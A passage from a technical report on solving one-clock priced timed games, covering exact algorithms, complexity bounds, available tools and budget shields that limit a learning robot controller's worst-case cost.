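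The factor n + 1 comes from resets. The algorithm counts the locations that a reset can enter, at most n, and solves one layer of the game for each possible number of resets so far. The factor 2m + 1 comes from the guards' endpoints, at most two per guard, plus 0. Between two neighbouring endpoints, a transition is either available the whole time or not at all, so the algorithm can drop the guards there. It rescales each interval to length 1 and multiplies the rates by the interval's original length, which leaves the costs unchanged.

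Some options exist only at the end of an interval. For example, a player may stay in a location until the next interval begins, and the solver already has the value of doing so. A simple game has no guards to restrict this option to time 1. Max doesn't need a guard, because waiting before taking the option never lowers the cost. For Min, the algorithm routes the option through an extra location owned by Max, with the highest rate in the game. Min gains nothing by leaving early, because Max can wait there for the rest of the interval.

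At time 1 no more waiting is possible, so the simple game becomes a finite weighted game. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest paths to a goal by repeatedly settling the remaining location with the smallest distance. Hansen and colleagues use an extension by Khachiyan and colleagues that allows for an opponent. If the smallest distance belongs to a location where Max chooses the move and still has other options, the algorithm deletes the move that gives that distance, since Max will choose another if possible.

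```
FINITE-GAME(G)                      # no time passes
  value[goal] = 0; value of every other location = infinity
  open = all locations except the goal
  while open is not empty:
    pick a location L in open and a transition e from L with the
        smallest weight(e) + value[target(e)]
    if Min owns L, or e is the only transition left at L:
        value[L] = weight(e) + value[target(e)]
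        choice[L] = e
        remove L from open
    else:
        delete e from L             # Max has a better option
  return value, choice
```

The algorithm works backwards from time 1. Given the values at time x, it computes those at a slightly earlier time x − h. If h is small enough, every player either moves at once or waits until x. The algorithm therefore gives each location L an extra transition, "wait", which leads straight to the goal and has weight v(L, x) + h · rate(L), and solves another finite game. It treats h as infinitely small, so it compares the main parts of two costs first and the multiples of h only if the main parts are equal.

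The solution also gives each location L a number b(L), the cost rate of the location where play from L first waits. If play reaches the goal without waiting, b(L) is 0. As the algorithm moves back in time, the value of each location rises along a straight line with slope b(L). The lines remain correct until another option becomes as good as the one chosen. The algorithm finds the nearest such time, solves a new finite game there and continues. These times include every event point, where the slope of some location's value changes.

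```
SIMPLE-GAME(G)                      # clock from 0 to 1
  v(., 1), strategy(., 1) = FINITE-GAME(G)
  x = 1
  while x > 0:
    H = G with an extra transition "wait" from every location L
        to the goal, of weight v(L, x) + h * rate(L)
    solve FINITE-GAME(H); write each value as v(L, x) + h * b(L)
    line of a transition e at time t:
        weight(e) + v(target(e), x) + b(target(e)) * (x - t)
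    line of "wait" at L:  v(L, x) + rate(L) * (x - t)
    y = latest time before x at which, in some location, the line
        of an unchosen transition meets that of the chosen one
        (ignore lines that already meet at x; y = 0 if none is left)
    for every location L and every t with y <= t < x:
        v(L, t) = v(L, x) + b(L) * (x - t)
        strategy(L, t) = choice[L]
    x = y
  return v, strategy

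ONE-CLOCK-GAME(G)                   # weights and rates >= 0
  r = number of locations that a reset can enter
  for k = r, r - 1, ..., 0:         # k = number of resets so far
    turn each reset into an exit that costs its weight plus the
        value at clock 0 in layer k + 1 (infinity if k = r)
    solve FINITE-GAME at the last guard endpoint
    for each interval between endpoints, from last to first:
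        solve SIMPLE-GAME on the interval, stretched to length 1
        solve FINITE-GAME at the interval's left endpoint
  return the curves of layer 0
```

The sweep handles loops without special treatment because Dijkstra's method deals with any loops in each finite game. It also does not need to find the location with the lowest rate.

### The robot's value function

The robot example has no resets and its guards compare the clock only with 0 and 2, so it needs one simple game, although the general bound for four locations and five transitions is 5 × 11 = 55. By hand, it is easier to let the clock run from 2 back to 0 than to stretch the interval. The junction is urgent, so it gets no "wait" transition, and the robot can only wait in a lane until the door opens.

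At x = 2, the remaining cost is 1 in lane A and 7 in lane B. Dijkstra's method settles lane A first. It then finds the junction's transition to lane A, which has a total cost of 1, and deletes that transition because Max can still choose lane B. It settles lane B next, at 7, and then the junction and the aisle, also at 7.

Just before x = 2, with h units of time left:

- Lane A costs 1 + 10h and lane B costs 7 + h.
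- Max chooses lane B at the junction, so the junction's value is 7 + h.
- In the aisle, waiting until 2 costs 7 + 5h and committing now costs 7 + h. The robot commits.

The cost is 9 − x through lane B and 21 − 10x through lane A. The lane A cost rises faster going back in time, and the two costs are equal at x = 4/3. This is the only event point inside the interval, and both lanes, the junction and the aisle have the value 23/3 there.

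Just before x = 4/3, lane A costs 23/3 + 10h and lane B costs 23/3 + h, so Max now chooses lane A. In the aisle, committing costs 23/3 + 10h but waiting costs only 23/3 + 5h. The robot waits, and its value at any earlier reading is

23/3 + 5(4/3 − x) = 43/3 − 5x.

No other lines meet before x = 0, so the sweep is finished.

| Location | Value for 0 ≤ x ≤ 4/3 | Value for 4/3 ≤ x ≤ 2 | Best choice |
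|---|---|---|---|
| Lane A | 21 − 10x | 21 − 10x | wait for the door |
| Lane B | 9 − x | 9 − x | wait for the door |
| Junction (Max) | 21 − 10x | 9 − x | lane A before 4/3, lane B after |
| Aisle | 43/3 − 5x | 9 − x | wait before 4/3, commit from 4/3 on |

At x = 0 the aisle's value is 43/3, or 14⅓, matching the direct calculation in the opening section. The curve also covers cases where the robot has departed from the best plan. If it is still in the aisle at x = 1.5, it should commit at once. The rest of the delivery then adds at most 7.5 to the 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 already accumulated, for a total of at most 15. If it commits too early, at x = 1, the value rises from 9⅓ in the aisle to 11 at the junction, which raises the guaranteed total by 1⅔, from 14⅓ to 16.

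Rutkowski's rule gives the aisle's curve in one step. The junction's curve falls at 10 per unit up to 4/3 and at 1 per unit after that. The aisle's rate is 5, so the rule replaces the steeper piece with a line of slope −5 and leaves the other unchanged.

By the same rule, the robot should commit at x = 4/3 if the aisle's rate is between 1 and 10, commit at once if it is above 10, and wait until x = 2 if it is below 1. If the designer measured the rate as 5 but it is really 6, the strategy remains optimal, but the guaranteed cost from x = 0 rises by 4/3 to 15⅔.

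### Negative weights

Negative weights can represent the energy a robot gains by charging its battery or recovers while braking. *One-Clock Priced Timed Games with Negative Weights* (Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2020) showed how to solve simple games with such weights.

With negative weights, values can rise as time passes. In one of Brihaye and colleagues' examples, Min is in a location with rate 4 and can move to either of two others, from which play reaches the goal by x = 1:

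- Max owns one of them. It has rate 3 and an exit of weight −7. Max waits as long as possible, so the cost from reading x is 3(1 − x) − 7 = −4 − 3x.
- Min owns the other, which has rate −16, and moving there adds 6. Min waits as long as possible, for a cost of 6 − 16(1 − x) = 16x − 10.

Min immediately moves to whichever option has the lower value. The two value lines cross at x = 6/19, so the game's value rises from −10 at x = 0 to about −4.95 at x = 6/19, then falls to −7 at x = 1. The value can rise with x because less time is left to recover energy.

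Hansen and colleagues' sweep does not work for these games because they allow negative weights. Dijkstra's method can settle the location with the smallest distance only if no later detour can reduce that distance, but a detour with negative weight can. The argument about resets also fails, because going round a loop with a negative total helps Min. In Monmege and colleagues' refund game from the opening section, Min may need more rounds as ε shrinks, so no fixed number of copies is enough for every ε.

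Brihaye and colleagues extended their method to games with resets, provided that no loop with a reset can have a negative total arbitrarily close to 0. The refund game does not meet this condition. Monmege and colleagues removed the condition, proving that the value function is computable for every one-clock game with integer weights. The journal version of their paper appeared in 2025.

Their construction unfolds the game into a finite tree. The first time a transition resets the clock, play continues in a new part of the tree. If the same transition resets the clock again, play has completed a loop, and the game stops. The final cost is then −∞ if the lowest total that Min can guarantee in one round of that loop is negative, and a large positive number otherwise. The idea is that Max has an optimal strategy that never completes a loop of negative value, and Min has no reason to complete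 any other.

On the refund game, however, this construction appears to give 1/3 instead of 1/2. One round of the loop costs 2t − 1, where Min chooses t. This is −1 at t = 0, so the loop has a negative value and Max must not complete it a second time. Max therefore has to end the game in the second round at a cost of 1 − t, which Min can make 0 by choosing t = 1. In the first round, Max can get either 1 − t by ending the game or 2t − 1 by looping. Min does best with t = 2/3, which gives 1/3 either way.

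The gap seems to be in the claim about Max's strategy. In the actual game, Max should end the game if Min chooses t = 0 but go round the loop if Min chooses t = 2/3, so the best strategy does use a loop of negative value. This casts doubt on the published proof, though the theorem may still be true. Until someone settles the question, a designer who needs negative weights should use only games that meet Brihaye and colleagues' condition.

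Even in those games, Min may need memory. If no loop contains a reset, Min has what Monmege and colleagues call a switching strategy, which combines two memoryless strategies with a step limit. Min uses the first strategy to go round loops of negative weight until play reaches the limit, then uses the second to reach the goal. A shield for such a game would have to store a table for each strategy and a step counter, whereas with non-negative weights it needs only one table and the current configuration.

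## How large and slow exact solutions become

The robot's value function has a single event point, so it can be stored in a few lines. In larger games, the number of event points determines how long an exact solution takes to compute and how much storage it needs, because the sweep solves one small finite game per event point and the shield has to store the straight pieces between them. If every location has two transitions, the known bounds guarantee a solution within hours only for games with up to about twelve locations. Many larger games are just as easy to solve, but a game with about 40 locations and a very simple structure can need millions of pieces.

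### What the upper bounds guarantee

Let n be the number of locations and m the number of transitions. The 2006 algorithm had a triply exponential bound on its running time. Rutkowski reduced the bound to 2^O(n²+m) in 2011, and Hansen and colleagues then lowered it to m·12^n·n^O(1). The O in Rutkowski's bound hides a constant factor in the exponent, and n^O(1) stands for some polynomial in n. For ten locations, 2^(n²) is about 10^30 and 12^n is about 62 billion.

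Hansen and colleagues also proved a second limit on the number of event points in a simple game, often much lower than 12^n. This limit is found by adding 1 to each location's number of outgoing transitions and multiplying the results. For ten locations with two transitions each, it is 3^10, or 59,049. The table combines this limit with their limit of (n + 1)(2m + 1) simple games and assumes 0.1 ms of computing time per event point.

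| Locations, with two transitions each | Simple games, at most | Event points in each, at most | Total time, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 451 | 59,049 | 44 minutes |
| 15 | 976 | 14 million | 16 days |
| 20 | 1,701 | 3.5 billion | 19 years |

Actual games can stay far below these limits. In the robot example, the product is 24 and the game has one event point. Hansen and colleagues mention that researchers commonly believe games from practice never have many event points, and they conjectured that the number of event points is always at most polynomial in n.

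These bounds are for non-negative weights. For arbitrary weights, Monmege and colleagues give an algorithm that takes exponential time even when the weights are measured by magnitude instead of number of digits. Their proof has the apparent gap described earlier.

### A game whose curves double at every level

Fearnley, Ibsen-Jensen and Savani (2020), in *One-Clock Priced Timed Games are PSPACE-hard*, disproved the conjecture with a family of simple games. Each game consists of two-location levels and can be built from the bottom up.

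- Level 0 has the goal on the left and a location of Max's with rate 1 on the right. Max waits there until time 1, so its value is 1 − x.
- Every level i above it has a location of Min's with rate 1 on the left and a location of Max's with rate 0 on the right. From both, one transition leads to the left location of level i − 1 with weight 1/2^i, and another leads to the right location of level i − 1 with weight 0.

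Above level 0, Min's locations have the highest rate in the game and Max's have the lowest, so neither player gains by waiting and both move on at once. Min's curve is therefore the lower of two curves from the level below, after adding 1/2^i to the left one, and Max's curve is the higher of the two. At level 1 the two curves are the constant 1/2 and the line 1 − x, which cross at x = 1/2. The next table shows the values over each quarter of the time, with an arrow where the value falls.

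| Location | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, Min | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 | 1/4 → 0 |
| Level 1, Max | 1 → 3/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Level 2, Min | 3/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 |
| Level 2, Max | 1 → 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 | 1/2 |

The curves at level 1 have two pieces each, and those at level 2 have four. The doubling continues because wherever one curve of a level is flat, the other falls. With the added weight of 1/2^i, the two curves cross at the midpoint of every piece, splitting it in two. A curve at level k therefore has 2^k pieces. With 20 levels, the game has 42 locations including the goal, and each of the two top curves has 1,048,576 pieces.

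The diagram of such a game looks simple. It has no loops, its only rates are 0 and 1, and it can be drawn without crossing lines. Waiting matters in only one location, so making all the others urgent would not make the game easier to solve.

Fearnley and colleagues used the same curves to prove that computing the value is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem solvable in memory polynomial in the input size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PSPACE-hard problem.

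The proof divides the time from 0 to 1 into 2^n intervals, one for each way of setting n yes-or-no variables. After some adjustment, the alternating curves represent each variable's value in each interval as a peak (yes) or no peak (no). A location belonging to Max takes the higher of two curves, which computes "or", and one belonging to Min takes the lower, which computes "and". Combining these locations can turn any logical formula into a location whose curve peaks exactly where the formula is true. In a last location, Max can wait for the next peak, so the value there at time 0 depends on whether any interval has a peak. Computing this value therefore determines whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true, which is already NP-hard. Alternating such waiting locations between Max and Min gives the full result.

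Deciding whether some ε-optimal strategy begins with a given transition at time 0 is also PSPACE-hard if ε is small enough, so a shield cannot avoid the difficulty by computing only the next move.

For games without loops, Fearnley and colleagues showed that polynomial memory is enough to compute the value at a given moment. The solver runs the sweep and discards each piece after using it. This method helps a designer who only wants to know whether a budget is feasible from the start, but it still takes exponential time in the worst case and leaves no table for the shield.

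### Memory, lookup time and a little less precision

A value curve in a simple game is continuous, so the shield can store each piece as two numbers, the clock reading where it begins and the value there. At 8 bytes per number, the doubling games need the following:

| Levels | Pieces in each top curve | Memory for all value curves | Comparisons per lookup | Sweep at 0.1 ms per event point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
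| 10 | 1,024 | 65 kB | 10 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1 million | 67 MB | 20 | under 2 minutes |
| 30 | 1 billion | 69 GB | 30 | 30 hours |

Lookup is fast even in the worst case. Each step of a binary search compares the clock with the middle entry of the table and discards half of the table. If a simple game had the full 12^n event points, the search would take about 3.6n comparisons, or 144 for 40 locations, which takes any processor well under a millisecond. Memory is the tighter limit, because a small controller with a few megabytes cannot hold the table for 20 levels, although a desktop computer can compute it in minutes.

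Giving up a little optimality does not necessarily shrink the table. Fearnley and colleagues proved that in the game with k levels, any strategy within less than 1/2^k of the optimum has to change its instruction at least 2^(k−1) times. For k = 3, suppose Min's top location has the same instruction throughout one quarter of the time. There are three possibilities:

- Min always moves left or always moves right. The two moves differ by 1/8 at both ends of the quarter, and the one that is better at the beginning is worse at the end. Either choice therefore loses up to 1/8.
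- Min waits for the quarter to end. This costs 1/4 at rate 1, but the value falls by only 1/8 in that time, so Min again loses 1/8.

With 20 levels, a strategy needs at least 524,288 changes to keep its loss below a millionth, as many as the optimal strategy makes in the top location.

A designer can usually accept a loss of more than a millionth, and in this family a larger permitted loss makes the table much smaller. The two moves at level i never differ by more than 1/2^i. If Min always moves left at levels 11 to 20 and plays optimally below them, the total loss is less than 1/2^11 + 1/2^12 + …, which is below 1/1,000. Min then needs only the instructions for levels 1 to 10, which have 1,023 changes instead of about a million. Each halving of the permitted loss roughly doubles the table. This calculation depends on the family's particular weights, and there is apparently no theorem that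 a larger ε makes the table small in every game.

The values are easier to compress than the instructions. In a simple game, no value curve rises, and none falls faster than the highest rate r. The shield can therefore store the value at N + 1 evenly spaced clock readings and use the last one at or before the current reading. This value is never too low and is too high by at most r/N. For the game with 20 levels, using 100 intervals replaces 4.2 million pieces with about 4,200 numbers, with an error of at most 0.01.

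### Games that stay small

If the cost is elapsed time, with every rate 1 and every weight 0, Hansen and colleagues' algorithm takes polynomial time because none of the simple games has an event point inside its interval. A model with 40 locations, 20 guard endpoints and resets into 10 locations produces at most 220 simple games. Each has one straight piece per location, so there are at most 8,800 pieces in total. This case covers guarantees such as "after an alarm, the arm reaches its parking position within 3 seconds". With one clock, a designer can solve such a game exactly, whatever its structure.

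Trees, in which play never reaches the same location by two different routes, are also easy. Fearnley and colleagues showed that if k endings lie below a location, every piece of its curve lies on one of k straight lines. Since k lines cross at no more than k(k − 1)/2 points, a tree with n locations has at most on the order of n³ event points. The robot example is a tree with two endings, one for each lane, and its two lines cross at 4/3. Any game without loops can be unfolded into a tree, but the tree may be much larger than the game. The doubling game with 20 levels unfolds into a tree with more than a million branches.

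Games without an opponent can also be solved in polynomial time. So can games in which every transition has a reverse. In these games, Max can send play straight back whenever Min enters one of Max's locations, so Min never does. This makes the games easier to solve, but it also makes them poor models.

Small whole-number weights also prevent the explosion. Brihaye and colleagues solve simple games in pseudo-polynomial time, that is, time polynomial in the number of locations and the largest weight. Writing the 20-level doubling game in whole numbers requires weights up to 524,288 in the smallest unit, so a robot model that counts whole joules up to a few hundred cannot contain such a game.

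A designer can create this case by rounding every weight and rate up to a multiple of some coarse unit. The guarantee still holds because rounding up never lowers a run's total weight. For a run with N transitions and total time T, rounding overstates the total weight by at most N + T units.

### Dividing time into steps

The usual alternative to an exact solution is to let things happen only at fixed steps, which turns the model into a finite game with any number of timers. For the robot, the guarantee improves as the steps get shorter:

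| Step | Best moment to commit | Guaranteed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.33 | 14.35 |
| none (exact) | 4/3 | 14⅓ |

The two possible totals change by 5 and 4 per unit of time, so a step of length h adds at most 20h/9 to the guarantee, or about 0.02 when h = 0.01.

Each extra timer multiplies the number of states. With 0.1-second steps up to 60 seconds, two timers give about 361,000 states per location and three give about 217 million. Dividing time into steps is therefore practical for two timers but not for many more.

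Dividing time into steps can be the better choice even with one clock. With 100 steps, the doubling game with 20 levels has only 4,242 states. The values at the steps are exact because no player waits except Max at level 0, who waits until time 1. The exact solution is large because it describes how the value changes within a millionth of the time unit, and few shields need that much detail.

A digital controller that runs once every 0.1 time units can act only at its own steps, so the step model describes its moves accurately, apart from jitter. For example, the controller can act at 1.3 but not at 4/3. The environment, however, acts between steps, and a model that ignores this can give a guarantee that is too low.

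Suppose the robot waits at a crossing for a pedestrian, who leaves at a time t of their choosing, by x = 1 at the latest. Waiting costs 10 per unit. As soon as the pedestrian has left, the robot either takes a detour of weight 5 to the goal, or enters a lane with rate 20 and reaches the goal when a gate opens at x = 1. The totals are

- detour: 10t + 5
- lane: 10t + 20(1 − t) = 20 − 10t

and the robot takes the lower one. The worst case is t = 0.75, where both come to 12.5. With steps of 0.5, the pedestrian can leave only at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the robot's totals are 5, 10 and 10. The step model therefore gives a value of 10, and a budget of 11 looks safe when it is not. Steps of 0.1 give 12, which is still too low.

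A one-clock game can restrict the controller to acting at fixed time steps while leaving the environment free to act between them. The designer takes one step as the unit of time and gives each of Min's transitions a guard that holds only at whole numbers, while Max's transitions keep their original guards. For the robot with steps of 0.1, this produces 21 guard endpoints and 20 simple games, and the exact value of the new game is 14.5. The method requires every clock reset to happen at a step, because if the environment resets the clock between steps, whole numbers on the clock no longer match the times when the controller runs.

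### Which tools exist

UPPAAL is the main maintained tool for timed games. UPPAAL's *Changelog* dates version 5.0.0 to June 2023. UPPAAL 5 includes the game solver from Tiga and the learning methods from Stratego, so nobody needs the stand-alone Tiga, which was last released in 2014. UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* also offers a newer development snapshot, 5.1.0-beta6, and two special versions from 2026. The software is free only for academic use, and companies need a commercial licence.

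UPPAAL has no documented game query for the lowest worst-case weighted cost, but its query with a time limit covers the elapsed-time case above.

Stratego handles costs, but when it refines a safe strategy, it minimises only the expected cost, as an example in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* illustrates. It learns the refinement from simulated runs and divides continuous quantities such as clocks into ranges as it does so. For the delivery robot, this method would have the same weakness as an agent trained on average cost.

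One of the special versions, COSHY, computes shields on a grid. The user names the variables and the number of intervals for each, and the tool finds the safe actions for every cell. The documentation's example, a water tank with 5 locations and 24 water-level intervals, has 120 cells. A user could apparently include the accumulated cost as a variable and require it to stay below the budget. With 5 locations, 20 intervals for the clock and 150 for the cost, the robot example would have 15,000 cells. But the documentation describes the method as approximate, and a safety query does not make the robot reach its goal.

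The closest thing to a ready-made solver dates from 2004, when Bouyer, Cassez and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Optimal Strategies Using HyTech*, solved the game behind the robot example with about 60 lines of code for HyTech, a research tool for hybrid systems. They turned the cost into a variable that starts at some budget and decreases during the run. HyTech computes all the states from which the controller can reach the goal with this variable still at 0 or above, and the value is the lower limit of the starting budgets that suffice. An optimal strategy exists if the controller can win with exactly that budget; if it needs strictly more, strategies can only get arbitrarily close to the value.

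The HyTech program accepts any number of clocks, but Bouyer and colleagues' guarantee that it stops applies only if all clocks have an upper limit and every cycle has at least some fixed positive weight. It works by value iteration, which always finishes on one-clock games with non-negative weights, so in principle it should handle those games. Hansen and colleagues showed that the number of rounds is at most exponential in n, though each round must process entire curves.

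No public tool seems to implement Rutkowski's algorithm or the sweep, although Hansen and colleagues called their sweep algorithm "an attractive candidate for implementation", so a builder who wants exact one-clock solutions will probably have to write the solver. It should use exact fractions, because the sweep repeatedly checks whether two lines meet at the same moment, and a rounding error can select the wrong transition for a whole interval. These fractions remain manageable in simple games without loops and with whole-number rates, where Fearnley and colleagues proved that the number of digits is at most polynomial in the size of the game.

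## Turning the worst-case cost into a run-time shield

For each location, the solver produces a cost curve and a list of instructions for the fallback strategy, the ε-optimal strategy that the shield follows when it takes over from the agent. To keep every run within a budget B, the shield needs only one more number, the cost of the run so far. The rule and proof below are derived here from the definition of the value, not taken from a published paper. The closest published rules are for discrete-time models.

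### The permission rule

Let w be the cost so far and Val(s) the value of configuration s. The shield lets the agent wait or take a transition as long as the new cost and the new configuration satisfy

w + Val(s) ≤ B − ε.

When the agent has waited as long as this allows, the shield takes over and follows the fallback strategy to the goal.

The difference B − w − Val(s) is the slack, so the rule keeps the slack at ε or more. Because the value is based on the best options for both Min and Max, the agent's moves can never increase the slack and the environment's moves can never reduce it. The agent can therefore use the slack for moves that are not the best ones against a hostile environment, and the slack grows whenever the environment is less hostile than it could be.

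To prove that the total stays within B, we assume that the initial value is at most B − ε, so the inequality holds before the first move.

1. The agent's waits and transitions preserve the inequality, because the shield permits no others.
2. The environment's moves preserve it too. In one of Max's locations, the value is the highest total Max can get from any move, counting the cost of the move and the value afterwards. Whatever Max does, w rises by no more than Val(s) falls.
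3. If the agent reaches the goal by itself, the value there is 0, so the total is at most B − ε.
4. If the shield takes over in configuration s, the fallback strategy adds at most Val(s) + ε, so the total is at most w + Val(s) + ε ≤ B.

With ε = 0, the shield blocks a move only if w + Val(s) exceeds B, in which case no strategy can guarantee a total of at most B. A positive ε also blocks some safe moves, so it should be small.

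The shield observes w, but no guard in the game tests it, so the game still has only one clock. The value of a configuration doesn't depend on the cost already accumulated, so the same curves work for every w and every B. An operator can give each delivery a different budget without solving the game again. If the robot has already used 0.5 on a detour, the shield starts from w = 0.5.

The shield remains valid if the stored values are too high. If U(s) ≥ Val(s) for every s, then w + U(s) ≤ B − ε implies the original inequality, and the only drawback is that the shield intervenes earlier. The compressed table from the previous section rounds values up, so it gives a valid shield.

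The proof also works with several clocks if the designer has a memoryless strategy whose worst-case cost from every configuration is known, and uses that cost in place of Val(s) + ε. An exact one-clock solution gives the lowest possible worst-case cost, which leaves the agent as much freedom as the budget allows.

### The robot with a budget of 16

The delivery robot has an optimal strategy, so ε can be 0. While it waits in the aisle, w = 5t. Committing at t takes it to the junction, where the value is the larger of 21 − 10t and 9 − t. Adding w gives 21 − 5t and 9 + 4t. The shield permits the robot to commit when both are at most 16, which is from t = 1 to t = 1.75.

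| Agent proposes to commit at | Cost so far | Value at the junction | Worst-case total | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 15 | 18 | refuses |
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 16 | permits |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | permits |
| 1.75 | 8.75 | 7.25 | 16 | permits, or commits itself |

After refusing the proposal at 0.6, the shield can leave the agent in control and let it try again later, because waiting is still permitted. At 1.75, waiting any longer would break the rule, so the shield commits if the agent still hasn't. A command that takes effect even slightly after 1.75 could exceed the budget, so a real shield has to act earlier.

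If the agent commits at 1.5, the slack at the junction is 1. If the traffic system then chooses lane A, which adds less cost than lane B at that point, the remaining cost is 6 and the slack rises to 2.5. This robot has no decisions left that could use the extra slack, but in a longer task the agent could use it later.

The budget determines how much the agent can gain from what it has learned. Suppose again that the traffic system picks lane A nine times out of ten, so the agent minimises its average cost by committing as late as possible.

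| Budget | Permitted moments | Lowest average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 14⅓ | 4/3 only | 14.33 |
| 15 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 13.65 |
| 16 | 1 to 1.75 | 12.63 |
| 17 | 0.8 to 2 | 11.60 |

With B = 14⅓, the value of the game, the shield leaves the agent no choice and could run the robot without it. Each extra unit of budget widens the window by 0.45 until it reaches the limit at t = 2. With B = 17, the shield no longer changes what this agent does, but it still stops an agent that commits before t = 0.8.

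### The same idea in discrete time

Chatterjee, Novotný and colleagues (2016) use an earlier, discrete version of this rule in *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs (Technical Report)*. Their agent collects rewards over time in a world it can only partly observe. It should have a high average payoff, but every run must yield at least a given minimum. The agent may take an action only if the immediate reward, plus the payoff it can still guarantee afterwards, is at least the amount still needed to reach the minimum.

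In their example, a robot mines ore of one of two types. Guessing the more likely type gives the highest average payoff, 45, but a wrong guess gives 0. Using a sensor first guarantees 25. If the payoff must be at least 5, the robot can try a safe but unreliable mining method twice before using the sensor, which gives an average of 37 and guarantees 6.25. The first failed attempt gives no new information about the ore, but after the second the robot has to use the sensor. The permitted actions therefore depend on the payoff so far as well as on the state, just as the robot's window depends on w.

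Chatterjee and colleagues proved that a policy guarantees the minimum if and only if it uses only actions their rule permits. They also proved that underestimating the guaranteed future payoff is safe. In the timed game, this underestimate corresponds to overestimating the cost.

A shield for batteries is closer to the robot's task. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2022) computes the lowest battery level from which an agent can still reach its goal with probability 1 without ever running out. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome leaves the agent with at least the level needed from that point. The agent tracks the battery level separately, because including it in the model's states would multiply their number by the battery's capacity. If the battery sensor is inaccurate, the agent can subtract the largest possible error from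 the reading. With a cost meter, the error must be added to w instead.

They tested the shield with a planning algorithm on seven problems, with 100 runs for most of them.

| Problem | Battery lasted, unshielded | Battery lasted, shielded | Reached the goal, unshielded | Reached the goal, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, 8 × 8 grid | 61% | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| Underwater vehicle, 20 × 20 grid | 6% | 100% | 5% | 87% |
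| Electric car in Manhattan | 99% | 100% | 56% | 50% |

The Manhattan model has 22,434 states, and computing its shield took 65 seconds. On this model, the unshielded planner reached the goal slightly more often by taking a quick route with a small risk of emptying the battery. The comparison on the underwater grids probably overstates the shield's benefit, because the unshielded planner learned about battery levels only through the penalty for running out.

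### An agent that never arrives

The shield built by Ajdarów and colleagues keeps the goal reachable but does not make the agent go there. Even with the shield, the Manhattan car reached its goal in only half of the runs before time ran out. They suspect that the costs along the way gave the planner too little information about where to go.

The permission rule has the same gap. Suppose the robot starts at a charging station where cost accumulates at rate 0. It can switch between two charging modes at no cost, and each switch resets the clock. Leaving for the aisle is also free and resets the clock, so the value at the station is 14⅓. With B = 16, the slack stays at 1⅔ however many times the robot switches. The shield therefore never takes over from an agent that keeps switching, and the robot never delivers anything. Such a run has infinite cost by definition, although the meter shows 0.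 The proof above does not cover this case, because the agent neither reaches the goal nor triggers the fallback.

Chatterjee and colleagues' rule avoids the problem because their rewards are discounted. Each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, so the beginning of a run nearly determines its payoff. In the delivery task, by contrast, the endless run is unacceptable even though every finite part of it is acceptable.

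No better permission rule can close the gap without excluding some acceptable behaviour. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved that in parity games, a broad class of games on finite graphs that includes reaching a goal, a most permissive winning strategy exists only if the game is essentially a safety game. Their argument carries over to the charging station:

- A strategy that permits one switch and then makes the robot leave always reaches the goal.
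- The same is true of strategies that permit two switches, or a thousand, or any other fixed number.
- A most permissive strategy would have to permit everything that any of these strategies permits, so it could never refuse the next switch.
- An agent could then switch modes for ever without breaking the rule, so this strategy would not always reach the goal.

This cannot happen in a safety game, because any run that breaks the rule does so at the moment it enters a bad state.

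### Limiting the agent's free moves

The simplest repair is to choose one of these fixed numbers, K. The shield counts the agent's transitions and, after K of them, follows the fallback strategy to the goal. The slack is still at least ε then, so the total stays within B. The environment can't delay the handover forever by moving only between its own locations, because a state where it could do so would have infinite value, and the shield would not have let play reach it.

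A single endless wait in a location with rate 0 has the same effect as endless switching, so the shield also needs a limit D on each wait, unless the model already limits the clock. The full procedure is:

```
SHIELD(B, eps, K, D)              # requires Val(start) <= B - eps
  w = 0; moves = 0
  until the run reaches the goal:
    L, x = current location and clock reading
    if the environment owns L:
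        observe its wait and transition; add their cost to w
    else if moves = K:
        follow the fallback strategy to the goal
    else:
        last = longest wait d <= D with
               w + rate(L) * d + Val(L, x + d) <= B - eps
        while the agent has waited for d <= last:
            if it proposes a transition e that leads to s:
                new = w + rate(L) * d + weight(e)
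                if new + Val(s) <= B - eps:
                    carry out e; w = new; moves = moves + 1
                    start the next round of the outer loop
                else: ignore the proposal
        if the agent has still not moved after last:
            follow the fallback strategy to the goal
```

The value curves consist of straight pieces, so the shield can compute `last` when play enters a location. It can also compute the intervals in which each transition is permitted and send them to the agent in advance, as a pre-shield. However, the curves can jump at whole numbers. If the agent's only permitted exit has the guard x < 1, waiting is safe at every reading below 1 but not at 1, so there is no last safe moment. The shield must then take over some fixed time before 1. Guards written with ≤ avoid this problem.

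Any K gives a valid guarantee, including K = 0, which leaves everything to the fallback strategy. A larger K gives the agent more freedom but allows longer delays. Bernet and colleagues offer some guidance on choosing K. For every parity game, they construct a strategy that permits everything any memoryless winning strategy permits. They turn the game into a safety game by adding counters and treating an overflow as a bad state. When the objective is to reach a goal in a finite game, counting up to the number of states outside the goal is enough. A one-clock game has infinitely many configurations, but the previous section bounded the number of steps that some ε-optimal strategies need, and a K of that size lets those strategies finish.

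If the agent is limited to K moves and uses them all at the charging station, it has none left in the aisle, so the shield decides when to commit there. To prevent this, the designer can set separate limits for different parts of the task, provided that the agent can't return to an earlier part and restart its count.

The other repair is to give every loop a cost. If each switch at the station adds 0.1, the slack of 1⅔ allows 16 switches and the shield blocks the seventeenth. The shield needs no separate limit, because an endless run would exceed any budget after finitely many steps. But the agent's detours still use up the budget. After 16 switches, only 14.4 is left, and the window for committing has shrunk from 0.75 time units to 0.03.

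### Budget shields without a solved game

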